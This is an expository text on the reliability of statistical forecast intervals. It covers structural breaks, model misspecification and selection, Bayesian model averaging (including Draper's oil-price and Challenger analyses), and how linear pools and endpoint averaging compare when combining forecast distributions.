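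The same study also shows how much a choice made on the data can affect coverage. The researchers smoothed a regression's coefficients across forecast years and used validation data to set the strength of the smoothing penalty. For populations starting below 1.5 births per woman, the chosen version's 80% intervals covered 79.6% of values in years 11 to 15, while a version with a penalty one tenth as strong covered only 64.7%. Another forecaster could easily have chosen the weaker penalty, because the two versions' validation losses differed by just 0.1% and the weaker penalty came out best in 23% of resampled data sets.

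Coverage also varied widely between populations, even when the average was good. The 95% intervals from NeuralTFR, the researchers' own neural network, contained every actual value in 57% of populations but fewer than 80% of the values in 6% of them. Because the forecast periods overlap and neighboring countries often follow similar trends, all these percentages are less certain than the number of populations suggests.

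### Shifts in the mean

Hendry and Clements (2001) argue in *Economic Forecasting* that most serious forecast failures are caused by changes in the process that generates the data. They list nine sources of error. Six come from three problems (shifts, wrong structure and poor estimates), each of which can affect either a model's fixed parts, such as its mean and trend, or the parts that vary around them. The other three are mismeasured data, changes in the size of the shocks, and the accumulation of shocks over the horizon. They conclude from theory, simulations and the record of economic forecasting that shifts in the mean or trend do the most damage, because they push forecasts off in the same direction period after period.

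Other changes can be much less harmful. If the coefficient in the earlier autoregression drops from 0.8 to 0.5 just after the forecast, while the mean stays the same, the 95% interval would still cover about 92% of values one step ahead. Ten steps ahead it would cover 99%, because shocks now fade faster, which makes the interval too wide.

Hendry and Clements illustrate a shift in the mean with a series that varies around a constant level until the level jumps once. Suppose the series has 50 observations with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and the jump is 2. One forecaster predicts the average of all the data, and another predicts no change from the latest value. Both base their 95% intervals on the size of their past errors.

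| When the mean jumps | Coverage, average of all data | Coverage, no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 95% |
| Five periods before the end of the data | 69% | 95% |
| Just after the forecast | 48% | 71% |

If the jump came five periods before the end, the average still mostly reflects the old level, but the no-change forecast reflects the new one. If the jump comes just after the forecast, both forecasts are too low by 2 on average, and the no-change forecast has better coverage only because its interval is 41% wider. That extra width is unnecessary when the mean never jumps.

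Chatfield concedes that no method of calculating forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed after a sudden change in structure, such as those that followed the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War. The M4 result suggests that coverage can still be right on average, even though the intervals fail for many of the series that break. A method can't predict a particular break, but with enough series it can estimate how often large errors occur and widen its intervals accordingly.

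Hendry and Clements also tested model selection in simulations, using a strategy that starts with a large model and removes terms that appear unnecessary. They found no evidence that it caused significant overfitting, described the effects of selection as "relatively small", and concluded that selection was unlikely to explain forecast failure.

This conclusion applies only to forecast failure, by which they mean a significant deterioration from the accuracy a forecaster expected. A 95% interval that covers 90% of values would often not count as a failure, though it misses twice as often as it should. Their simulations also used only one careful strategy, which is very different from screening dozens of weak predictors. Selection can even make a shift more harmful. If a search adds an irrelevant variable to the model, a later jump in that variable will disturb the forecasts.

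### A wrong model or a changed process?

One can rarely tell from real data whether an interval missed because the process changed or because of the choice of model. If the mean jumps five periods before the end of the data, for example, the process has changed, but a different model would have kept full coverage, so one could blame either.

The distinction also depends on which models the forecaster considers. A model that never changes can describe a mean that jumps at random about once every twenty years. A forecaster who used that model would publish wider intervals from the start and would treat a jump as an ordinary large shock. Economists treat regular, lasting changes this way when they use models with a unit root.

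How coverage changes with the horizon doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 is correct, but its mean rises by 3 just after the forecast. Coverage of the 95% intervals would be 91% one step ahead and 63% ten steps ahead. If the series had instead been a random walk all along and the forecast started at the mean, as in the earlier example, coverage would be 95% one step ahead and 70% ten steps ahead. Coverage falls with the horizon in both cases, and one series provides far too few outcomes to tell the two patterns apart.

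In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (1997), Makridakis and Hibon investigated why ARIMA models had forecast the 1,001 series less accurately than simpler methods. They blamed the usual practice of removing trends by differencing. Forecasts were more accurate when the forecast trend flattened out over time because, they said, few real trends continue steadily. This result has the same ambiguity, since flattening the trend would help whether differencing was the wrong structure from the beginning or the trends changed after the fitting period.

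Comparing models trained on the same data can help show whether the choice of model is to blame. In the fertility group where BayesTFR's coverage fell to 63%, NeuralTFR and the smoothed regression had wider intervals and better interval scores. All three had learned from the same histories, so at least part of BayesTFR's shortfall probably came from its structure. However, all three also predicted that fertility would rise after 2006 in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, where it kept falling as people married later or not at all. Few populations had ever had such low fertility, so the models had few similar cases to learn from, and choosing a different one of the three would not have avoided the error.

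### Separating misspecification from estimation

González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, simulate an unchanging process and divide the average squared forecast error into three parts:

average squared error = unavoidable error + misspecification + estimation

The unavoidable error is what remains when the forecaster knows the true model and its parameters. Misspecification is the extra error from using the wrong structure with the parameters that minimize its one-step error. The researchers found those parameters by fitting the wrong model to a very long simulated series. Estimation is the further error from estimating the parameters from a series of ordinary length.

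They tested this on a process that depends on one past value and one past shock:

xₜ = 0.8 × xₜ₋₁ + shockₜ − 0.3 × shockₜ₋₁

The table shows how much each part adds to the unavoidable one-step-ahead error with 100 observations. The AR(1) leaves out the past shock, and the MA(1) leaves out the past value.

| Fitted model | Added by misspecification | Added by estimation |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), the true model | 0% | 1.7% |
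| AR(1) | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| MA(1) | 25.4% | 1.0% |

With 1,000 observations the estimation error almost disappeared, but the effect of misspecification was as large as before. This supports Chatfield's point that more data do not necessarily remove errors in a model's structure. Adding lags to the autoregression made misspecification almost negligible from four lags onwards, but increased estimation error.

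A wrong structure can therefore do almost no harm or quite a lot, and selection helps to avoid the harmful ones. With 100 observations, the MA(1) fits so much worse than the AR(1) that the AIC would rarely choose it. The forecaster is more likely to choose the AR(1), which adds about 3% to the squared error. González Sopeña and colleagues found similar differences among published models of road traffic. When they treated the largest model as true, leaving out its second autoregressive term did more harm than leaving out its past shock, and adding an unnecessary seasonal term did almost no harm.

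Larger errors don't necessarily lower coverage. A forecaster who fits the MA(1) to a long series will also see larger residuals, so the one-step interval will be wider and still cover about 95% of values. Two steps ahead, the AR(1)'s interval would be slightly too wide and cover about 96%. Coverage falls mainly when the fitted model is wrong about how quickly errors grow with the horizon, as when a forecaster uses an autoregression for a random walk. The decomposition can't compare those two models, because it requires the true and fitted models to use the same number of differences. It also assumes that the process never changes, so it can't split the coverage shortfall in a real forecasting competition among its causes.

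### How much is due to selection?

Gardner's 95% intervals fell 17 percentage points short of their nominal coverage, and having more data helped only up to a point. In the subset of 111 series, coverage was 57% when models were fitted to fewer than 20 observations, 80% with 20 to 29, and still 80% with more than 60. Since parameter uncertainty shrinks with more data, it can't explain most of the shortfall in the longer series.

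Parameter estimation explains some of the shortfall. Without the annual series, coverage was about 84% for nonseasonal series and 78% for seasonal ones, whose models also need an estimate for each month or quarter. By the optimism formula for regression, fitting five coefficients to 60 observations would reduce coverage from 95% to about 93%. Fitting 16 coefficients, roughly the number a monthly seasonal model requires, to 68 observations would reduce it to about 88%.

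Model selection probably accounts for only a few percentage points of lost coverage in ordinary forecasts of a single series with at least 50 observations. Simulations of order selection usually show losses of that size, and the ARMA intervals on real series had about the same coverage as Gardner's, even though they involved much more scope for selection. Selection can account for much more when a forecaster searches through many predictors with little data, or when validation barely distinguishes models with very different long-range intervals, as in the fertility regression.

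For typical competition series, that leaves about ten points to be explained by wrong structures and changed processes. Chatfield counts wrong structures as model uncertainty, even when a forecaster adopts them without any search, so model uncertainty may well be a larger problem than selection alone. But the competition results don't show how the ten points divide between wrong structures and changed processes, so they don't support ranking model uncertainty above structural change.

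## How does Bayesian averaging put disagreement between models into a forecast?

When a forecaster can't tell which of several models is right, Bayesian model averaging uses all of them. The forecaster gives each model a probability, works out the forecast distribution under each, and averages the distributions using the probabilities as weights. If the models disagree, the combined distribution covers the range of their forecasts, so a forecast interval taken from it allows for the disagreement.

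### Weighting the models

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief. They state a prior probability before seeing the data and use Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior probability afterwards. Model averaging applies this to whole models as well as to their parameters:

1. List the candidate models and give each a prior probability.
2. Calculate each model's marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all its parameter values in proportion to their prior probabilities.
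3. Multiply each model's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities, or weights.
4. Add up the models' forecast distributions, each multiplied by its weight. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

Draper points out that the ordinary practice of treating a chosen model as known is a special case of Bayesian averaging. It gives that model a prior probability of 1 and every other model a prior probability of 0, which no amount of data can raise.

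The marginal likelihood is often hard to calculate, so many analysts approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Take a model with one parameter. With n observations, the likelihood is roughly a bell curve around the best-fitting value. Let L be its height, and let i be the information about the parameter in one observation. The area under the curve is L × √(2π/(n × i)), and the prior density hardly changes across such a narrow peak, so:

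marginal likelihood ≈ L × (prior density at the peak) × √(2π/(n × i))

Suppose the prior is a normal curve centered on the peak and contains as much information as one observation. Its density there is √(i/2π), and the whole expression reduces to L/√n. Every further parameter divides it by √n again. For d parameters, multiplying the logarithm by −2 gives:

BIC = −2 × log L + d × log n

A model's weight is then proportional to its prior probability times exp(−BIC/2). Raftery (1995) derives this result in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* and converts differences in BIC into odds. If two models have equal prior probabilities, a BIC difference of 2 gives odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of the model with the lower BIC, and a difference of 10 gives about 150 to 1. Under other priors, the approximation's error doesn't shrink as data accumulate, although the terms it keeps eventually become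 much larger than the error.

The autoregression and the random walk from the earlier example show the effect of the penalty. Suppose the autoregression is true. If the forecaster already knows its mean and coefficient, the odds in its favor after 30 observations are typically about five to one. If the forecaster has to estimate both, the fit improves by chance, which typically multiplies the odds by 2.7, but the BIC's penalty divides the odds by 30. The autoregression ends up with a weight of only 31%. Its typical weight is 84% with 100 observations and 99.8% with 200.

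### Dividing up the variance

The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = weighted average of the models' variances + variance of their point forecasts

Here the second part is the weighted average of each point forecast's squared distance from the combined forecast. In the example, the series is 5 above its mean. Ten periods ahead, the autoregression forecasts 0.54 with a variance of 2.75, and the random walk forecasts 5 with a variance of 10. With equal weights the combined forecast is 2.77, and its variance is:

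6.37 + 4.98 = 11.35

Disagreement between the two forecasts therefore accounts for 44% of the variance. Draper calls this kind of breakdown a "model uncertainty audit". A forecaster who uses a single model sets the part due to disagreement to zero.

The mixture isn't a normal distribution, so the forecaster should find the interval's limits from the mixture itself instead of multiplying the standard deviation by 1.96. The table shows how the 95% interval depends on the weights.

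| Weight on the autoregression | 95% interval | Coverage if the autoregression is true | Coverage if the random walk is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.7 to 3.8 | 95% | 34% |
| 95% | −2.7 to 5.2 | 97% | 52% |
| 83% | −2.6 to 8.3 | 97% | 84% |
| 50% | −2.4 to 10.2 | 96% | 94% |
| 0% | −1.2 to 11.2 | 85% | 95% |

Even a modest weight on the random walk prevents most of the damage from wrongly trusting the autoregression. But the interval has 95% coverage only on average over the two models, and only if the weights are right.

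Averaging doesn't always produce a wider interval than a single model. If the series were at its mean, both models would forecast the same value and the second part would be zero. The combined variance would then be 6.37, less than the random walk's 10.

### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about factors such as supply, demand and economic growth. They described the reference scenario as a "plausible median case". They warned readers not to treat its projections as a forecast, but still concentrated on this scenario in their report.

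Draper gave the ten models equal weight under the reference scenario. Their average forecast for the 1986 oil price was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the models implied a 90% interval of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Other forecasts at the time were similar to Draper's average, and by one estimate governments and companies invested $500 billion based on them in the early 1980s.

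The $27 to $51 interval already allowed for disagreement between ten models, but it left out the other eleven scenarios and the error that each model would make even if its scenario came true. Draper's reanalysis added both. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. The Forum had not estimated the models' own errors, so he assumed a standard deviation equal to a quarter of each forecast.

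| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Differences between models under the same scenario | 363 | 41% |
| Each model's own forecast error | 178 | 20% |
| Total | 895 | |

The combined forecast had a mean of $46 and a 90% interval of about $20 to $92. Draper argued that this made a price of $13 unlikely but possible, and that anyone relying on the forecast would have hedged much more. However, $13 was below the distribution's 1% point of $14, so even a 98% interval would have missed it.

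Most of the added width was also on the high side, although the actual price was below the forecast. Two scenarios with a sudden drop in OPEC's production capacity had average forecasts of $82 and $121. Draper gave them a combined probability of 8%, but by his published figures they account for about two thirds of the total variance. They helped to raise the combined forecast from $39 to $46, further from the actual price, while the lower limit fell only from $27 to $20. Draper notes that one scenario, which combined lower demand, a technological breakthrough and greater OPEC capacity, looked rather like what happened. But its average forecast was still $29, and he gave it a probability of 4%.

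Draper chose the weights and the size of the models' errors rather than estimating them from past forecasts. He reports that other plausible scenario weights led to similar conclusions. He also considered standard deviations for the models' errors from 5% to 30% of each forecast, which would make those errors account for 1% to 26% of the variance. The study therefore shows how to combine several sources of uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about how large each one usually is.

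### The Challenger launch

Draper's other main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986 because a joint sealed by rubber O-rings failed. The night before the launch, engineers had worried that the forecast temperature of 31°F might make O-rings fail. None of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F meant extrapolating far beyond the data.

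In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the data available that night. They chose a logistic regression on temperature and estimated the probability that a joint's main O-ring would erode at 31°F. Draper instead used six models with equal prior probabilities. The first three in the table use different formulas for the curve linking temperature to the probability of erosion.

| Model | Posterior probability | Estimated chance of erosion at 31°F |
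|---|---|---|
| Probit | 30.0% | 85% |
| Logistic | 28.6% | 90% |
| Complementary log-log | 28.2% | 97% |
| Logistic, adding leak-test pressure | 6.4% | 88% |
| Logistic, adding temperature squared | 6.3% | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |

All but the last model fit the earlier flights almost identically, but they disagree at 31°F. The combined estimate was 88%, with a variance of 0.0338 + 0.0135 = 0.0473, about twice the variance under the logistic model alone. Draper's 90% interval ran from 33% to 100%, compared with 50% to 100% in the 1989 analysis.

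Almost all of this extra uncertainty comes from the last two models in the table. Draper's figures imply that without them the variance would fall to about 0.025, close to the logistic model's 0.023. The squared-temperature model has a posterior probability of only 6% but contributes more than 40% of the total variance. An analyst could reasonably have left it out because its curve can imply that risk falls again at low temperatures, and Murray Aitkin did leave it out in the discussion of Draper's paper. Aitkin averaged the remaining models in a different way and still found considerable uncertainty between them.

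Draper recommends looking for plausible alternative models that make different forecasts, which he calls "staking out the corners in model space". This matters more than the number of models. In the shuttle example, the three formulas that use temperature alone have 87% of the weight but make similar forecasts, so averaging just those three would widen the interval only a little.

Both analyses found the risk of launching unacceptably high, so the averaging didn't change the practical conclusion. John Pratt thought a glance at the plotted data was enough. He wrote that if risk doesn't fall as temperature drops, the data showed almost nothing about 31°F except that the probability of erosion was at least about 10%.

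### Do the averaged intervals cover enough?

The oil and shuttle examples have one outcome each, so they can't show whether averaging gives well-calibrated intervals. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, and most of the available tests are of regression models.

Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, found that averaging predicted better than any single model an analyst was likely to have chosen. A regression with 15 candidate predictors has 32,768 possible models, so they proposed two shortcuts. One, Occam's window, keeps only a small set of well-supported models. The other is a random search that visits models in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

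Averaging can reduce the optimism that a search for predictors creates. Suppose a useless predictor's estimated coefficient is two standard errors from zero in 100 observations. A significance test at the 5% level would keep the whole coefficient. With equal prior odds, the BIC gives the predictor a 42% probability of belonging in the model, so averaging would multiply its coefficient by 0.42 if the predictor is uncorrelated with the others. David Madigan reported that Occam's window largely solved the problem in Freedman's experiment with 50 columns of random numbers.

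*Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) also reports better predictions from averaging in several examples. One predicts body fat from 13 measurements in a data set of 251 men. In a comment printed with the paper, Draper tested a regression that kept all 13 predictors. Its 90% intervals contained 95.0% of the values used to fit it and 86.4% of those held out. This regression did better than any of the standard selection methods Hoeting and colleagues tried, but no better than averaging.

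The advantage over the full regression is uncertain because the 86.4% figure has a standard error of 3.3 points. Draper then simulated a data set ten times as large with the same averages and correlations. On this larger set, the full regression's intervals covered 89.2% of the held-out values, so there was almost no shortfall in coverage for averaging to correct.

Draper also called averaging's performance "hardly a rousing victory" in an example that predicted survival among patients with liver disease. Of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% of those whom stepwise selection placed there. Each figure had a standard error of five or six percentage points.

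These tests support averaging when there are many candidate predictors and limited data. They provide little evidence about time series at long horizons, where the choice between an autoregression and a random walk matters most.

### Where do the prior probabilities come from?

David Cox and John Tukey rejected prior probabilities for models. Draper answered Cox's charge of "bogus quantification" by arguing that a government with a fixed budget has to weigh the possible courses of the AIDS epidemic against each other somehow. Statisticians who provide only a chart of projections leave that weighing to intuition, which he called "bogus non-quantification". He added that Cox's probability models for observational data also rest on judgment, and that an analyst can vary the prior probabilities to see whether the answer changes.

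Tukey's more specific complaint was that adding near-copies of a model can narrow the combined forecast without adding evidence. Suppose one model has a forecast standard deviation of 3, several near-copies of another have 1, and all have the same point forecast and fit equally well. With equal prior probabilities, the combined standard deviation is 1.73 if there are three narrow models and 1.27 if there are twelve. Draper replied that an analyst should drop such duplicates or make them share one prior probability. If the narrow models shared half of the probability, the combined standard deviation would be 2.24 however many there were.

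Giving every model the same prior probability can also imply a strong belief about how many predictors matter. With 15 candidate predictors, it gives all 32,768 models equal probability and implies a chance of less than 2% that three or fewer predictors matter. A beta-binomial prior avoids this by first setting a probability for each number of predictors and then dividing that probability equally among the models of that size. Porwal and Raftery (2022) compared eight priors for models in simulations based on 14 real data sets, and the beta-binomial priors did better than equal probabilities.

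The priors for the parameters also matter. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, writes that averaging over separate models generally fails when these priors are weak. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example knows little about the autoregression's mean and spreads the prior for that mean evenly over a range 100 units wide, and the two models get equal weights. Widening the range to 1,000 units cuts the prior density near the true mean to a tenth, and the autoregression's marginal likelihood falls by the same factor. Its weight drops from 50% to 9%, although its forecast hardly changes. The random walk has no mean to estimate, so it gains weight only because the forecaster used a wider prior for the autoregression.

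Analysts often use standard priors to avoid making such choices case by case, but there are many of these, and Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery compared twelve for regression alone. Even users of the BIC disagree about which version to use. Draper preferred one that multiplies a model's weight by an extra factor of 2.5 for each parameter, while Raftery, in the discussion of Draper's paper, said the usual version was more accurate.

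If the series is long enough, Draper suggests setting the models' prior weights by forecasting from earlier dates and adjusting the weights until the intervals are well calibrated. Benedikt Pötscher objected that this uses the data twice, just as model selection does. Draper conceded that the method was circular but thought this a less serious fault than relying on one selected model.

### When one model takes all the weight

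A model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation, using only the observations before it, so a small advantage compounds. If one model typically gives the next observation a probability 5% higher than another does, the odds in its favor reach about 130 to 1 after 100 observations and 17,000 to 1 after 200. This can happen even if both models are wrong.

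Once one model has nearly all the weight, the part of the variance due to disagreement almost disappears, and the combined interval is no wider than that model's own. The model got that weight only by predicting better one step ahead, which is a poor guide to its interval ten steps ahead. If its estimate of how errors grow with the horizon is wrong, averaging no longer protects the forecaster.

Michael Lavine objected that, in the shuttle analysis, many more flights above 53°F would shrink the estimated uncertainty at 31°F to zero. David Spiegelhalter proposed adding finer variations of the models as the data increase, so that several always remain plausible, and Draper agreed. This keeps some disagreement in the forecast, but the interval then depends on which variations the analyst thinks to add.

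If no candidate model is true, a model's posterior probability can't be the probability that it is correct. Raftery instead interprets the marginal likelihood as a score for past predictions, so models that should predict new data better get larger weights. This interpretation justifies using the weights to make forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting intervals will have their stated coverage.

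Some forecasters use weights that don't assume one of the models is true. Kapetanios, Labhard and Price (2005), in *Forecasting using Bayesian and information theoretic model averaging*, replaced the BIC with the AIC, whose penalty for each parameter is 2 instead of log n. They forecast UK inflation from 58 economic variables. Bayesian averaging sometimes forecast well, but the AIC weights did better in a large share of cases and were the most robust method they tested. AIC and BIC weights can differ a great deal in short series. In the example with 30 observations, the BIC gave the autoregression a weight of 31%, while the AIC would give it 64%.

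Neither kind of weight allows for possibilities missing from the list. Draper considered reserving some probability for "other", to cover events like the 1973 oil embargo, but concluded that nobody could say how much to reserve or which outcomes to assign it to.

### One larger model

In a 1995 reply to Raftery's paper, Gelman and Donald Rubin agreed that standard significance tests failed on the problems he described, but objected to choosing a model without considering its purpose. They also thought that using the BIC for averaging as well as selection gave up much of what Bayesian methods offer. Gelman prefers to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. Draper calls this continuous model expansion, and he too thinks it is often better than averaging over a list of models.

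The autoregression and the random walk fit naturally into a larger model, since they differ only in whether the coefficient is 0.8 or 1. Suppose that after seeing the data the forecaster considers every value between 0.8 and 1 equally likely. With the series 5 above its mean, the variance ten periods ahead is:

5.18 + 1.58 = 6.76

The first part is again the average variance, and the second is the variance of the point forecasts across coefficients. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 7.8, compared with −2.4 to 10.2 when the forecaster considers only the coefficients 0.8 and 1 and weights them equally. The larger model gives a narrower interval because most of its coefficients produce forecasts between the two extremes.

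This is an improvement if the coefficient could be anything in the range. But if the series is exactly a random walk, the new interval contains only 81% of future values, while the two-model interval contains 94%. A continuous range gives no probability to any single value, including 1, even though a coefficient of exactly 1 means that shocks never fade.

Andy Grieve raised this problem in the discussion of Draper's paper, using an example from drug trials to argue that some simple models should have their own probability. Draper agreed that a simple model can be hard to fit into a continuous range, but suspected that this difficulty might sometimes mean the problem was badly framed. A forecaster who thinks shocks may be permanent can give some probability to a coefficient of exactly 1 and spread the rest over smaller values.

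Aart de Vos thought the oil and shuttle forecasts were overconfident mainly because they relied on fixed relationships. He wanted to expand the models differently, by letting the oil price, or the coefficients in a model of it, drift at random. The intervals would then widen with the forecast horizon even if the forecaster used only one model. This would also allow for gradual changes in the process, which an average of fixed models does not.

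A larger model takes more work because its parameters have to make sense across all the special cases. Some alternatives also don't lie on a continuous scale, such as the twelve oil scenarios, which had no natural values in between. When building a larger model isn't practical, Gelman accepts averaging over separate models, but would choose the weights that make the combined distribution predict best instead of using posterior probabilities.

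## Do combined forecasts without Bayesian weights have reliable intervals?

Averaging the forecasts of several models is often more accurate than choosing one of them, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. The interval's reliability depends on how the forecaster combines the models' distributions and how well calibrated each distribution is.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose one model forecasts sales of 385 units, another forecasts 415, and actual sales are 410. The squared errors are 625 and 25, which average 325. The average forecast is 400, and its squared error is only 100. The difference of 225 is the variance of the two forecasts around their average. The same relationship holds for any equally weighted set of forecasts:

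squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The averaged forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than the average of the models' squared errors, and averaging helps most when the models disagree. The averaged forecast can still be less accurate than the best model, as it is here, but forecasters rarely know in advance which model will be best.

Averaging forecasts doesn't by itself give an interval for the average. Suppose two models each have errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If their errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 7.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 9.7. The models' own intervals are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out how wide the combined interval should be.

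### Where the gain comes from

Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, investigated why a method called bagging improves forecasts. They used 4,004 series from the first and third M-competitions. For each series, bagging with exponential smoothing works like this:

1. Split the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.
2. Make 99 artificial series by drawing blocks of the remainder at random and adding the trend and seasonal pattern back.
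3. Use the AICc to choose a model for the real series and for each artificial one.
4. Average the 100 forecasts, leaving out the most extreme.

In one monthly series, the model selected for the real data was selected again for only 27 of the 99 artificial series.

Bagging varies the data, the model and the parameters together, so the researchers also tested versions that varied only one of them. To isolate model uncertainty, they fitted each selected type of model to the real series and weighted its forecast by how often it had been selected. The table shows average absolute errors, as a percentage of the midpoint between the forecast and the actual value.

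| What the forecaster averages over | Error, exponential smoothing | Error, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one selected model) | 13.90% | 14.71% |
| Data, models and parameters (bagging) | 13.70% | 14.04% |
| Models only | 13.65% | 13.99% |
| Parameters only | 13.76% | 14.45% |
| Data only | 13.95% | 14.48% |

Averaging over models alone reduced the error by 1.8% for exponential smoothing and 4.9% for ARIMA, slightly more than full bagging did, so the artificial series weren't essential to the gain. Weighting all the exponential smoothing models by an information criterion gave an error of 13.60%.

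These results seem to support Chatfield's view that model uncertainty matters more than parameter uncertainty, but Petropoulos and colleagues measured only the accuracy of point forecasts, not of prediction intervals. A source of uncertainty can widen an interval even if averaging over it doesn't make the point forecast more accurate. For example, if equally plausible parameter values would raise or lower a forecast by the same amount, averaging over them leaves the forecast unchanged but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

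### Averaging endpoints or distributions

The simplest way to combine intervals is to average their lower limits and their upper limits separately. Statisticians call this quantile averaging. For normal distributions, it amounts to averaging the means and the standard deviations.

A linear pool is a mixture like the one in Bayesian averaging, but the forecaster can use any weights that add up to 1. Unlike endpoint averaging, it keeps the disagreement between the point forecasts.

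Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate the difference between averaging endpoints and pooling with two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart. The sales forecasts of 385 and 415 are that far apart if each has a standard deviation of 10. The models' 95% intervals are then 365 to 405 and 395 to 435. Averaging the endpoints gives 380 to 420, the same interval as if both models had forecast 400. The pool's interval is 369 to 431. If one of the two models is true, the averaged endpoints contain only 68% of outcomes, while the pool's interval contains 95%.

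The autoregression and the random walk from the earlier example also differ in width. With equal weights, the pool gives the same 95% interval ten periods ahead as the equally weighted Bayesian mixture, while averaging the endpoints gives a narrower one:

| Method | 95% interval | Coverage if the autoregression is true | Coverage if the random walk is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged endpoints | −2.0 to 7.5 | 93% | 77% |
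| Linear pool | −2.4 to 10.2 | 96% | 94% |

Both examples assume that one of the models is true, which favors the pool. Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, endpoint averaging did better in surveys of professional economic forecasters, while pools were noticeably more accurate in studies of expert judgment. Studies of electricity prices have produced conflicting results. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise in which a single setting moves the result between the two methods. A forecaster can choose that setting using past forecasts.

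### Choosing weights by past performance

Equal weights are often hard to beat because estimated weights contain errors. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) note in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* that these errors can substantially increase the forecast's bias or variance.

With enough past forecasts, a forecaster can instead use stacking, which chooses the weights that would have made the pool predict best on held-out data, as measured by the highest average log score. To compute the pool's log score for a past date, the forecaster finds the height of each model's forecast distribution at the value that occurred, then takes the logarithm of the weighted average of these heights.

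Stacking weights can differ greatly from Bayesian ones. Suppose model A's distribution has a height of 0.4 at the actual value on 55 of 100 dates and 0.1 on the other 45, and the reverse is true for model B. With equal prior probabilities, Bayesian averaging gives A odds of about a million to one, because A's fourfold advantage compounds over ten extra dates. Stacking gives A a weight of only 58%, because B does well on the dates when A does badly. The geometric mean of the pool's height at the actual value is then 17% greater than A's.

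Wu and Griffin (2026) explain in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that Bayesian weights are optimal only if the true model is among the candidates. Choosing weights by log score, a method they credit to Hall and Mitchell (2007), doesn't require this. A forecaster can also score forecasts at the horizon that matters, such as ten periods ahead, instead of one step ahead. But a single series contains few independent ten-period outcomes, so the weights may be imprecise. The weights are also chosen to maximize the score, so the combined forecast's score on the same data will overstate its accuracy.

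### When a pool is too wide

Choosing good weights doesn't guarantee that a combined forecast's intervals will have the right coverage. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if every model is calibrated and their forecasts differ, a linear pool of those forecasts is too wide, whatever positive weights the forecaster uses.

Their proof uses the probability that each model gave, in each forecast, to values at or below the actual outcome. If a model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Averaging quantities that have the same variance but aren't perfectly correlated gives a smaller variance. The pool's probabilities therefore cluster towards the middle, so outcomes fall in its tails less often than they should.

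This doesn't contradict the example of the autoregression and the random walk. Only one of those models can be true, and the other's intervals are unreliable, but two models can both be calibrated if they use different information. Suppose sales are the sum of two independent influences and a random shock, all normal with a variance of 1. One model uses the first influence and the other uses the second, so each has a forecast-error variance of 2. The error of their average forecast has a variance of 1.5, but the pool's variance averages 2.5 because it includes the disagreement between the forecasts. The pool's 95% intervals would therefore contain about 98% of outcomes. Averaging the endpoints of the two models' intervals would leave out the disagreement, but the resulting intervals would still be too wide because they would be based on a variance of 2.

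The problem also appears in weather forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan pooled eight forecasts of the maximum temperature two days ahead at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They fitted the pool on 500 days, choosing the weights by log score, and tested it on another 559. The pool predicted better than any single forecast, but it was clearly too wide. The probabilities it gave to values at or below the outcome had a variance of 0.057, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. The eight forecasts were also somewhat too wide, with variances of 0.067 to 0.074.

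Intervals from single models usually cover too little, so the extra width from pooling will often improve them. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why pools have been so successful. However, the extra width may not exactly offset the models' errors.

### Recalibrating the pool

Forecasters can use past outcomes to correct a pool's width. One method multiplies the spread of each model's distribution by the same factor before mixing them. For the Seattle temperatures, the best factor was 0.77, which reduced the pool's typical standard deviation from 2.15 to 1.79 degrees.

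Another method keeps the models unchanged and adjusts the pool's probabilities with a fitted curve. For the temperatures, the curve changed a tail probability of 2.5% to about 0.7%, so the pool's original 95% interval was given a probability of 98.5%. On the test days, both corrections raised the forecast's typical probability density at the actual temperature by about 5%. The corrected forecasts were still slightly too wide.

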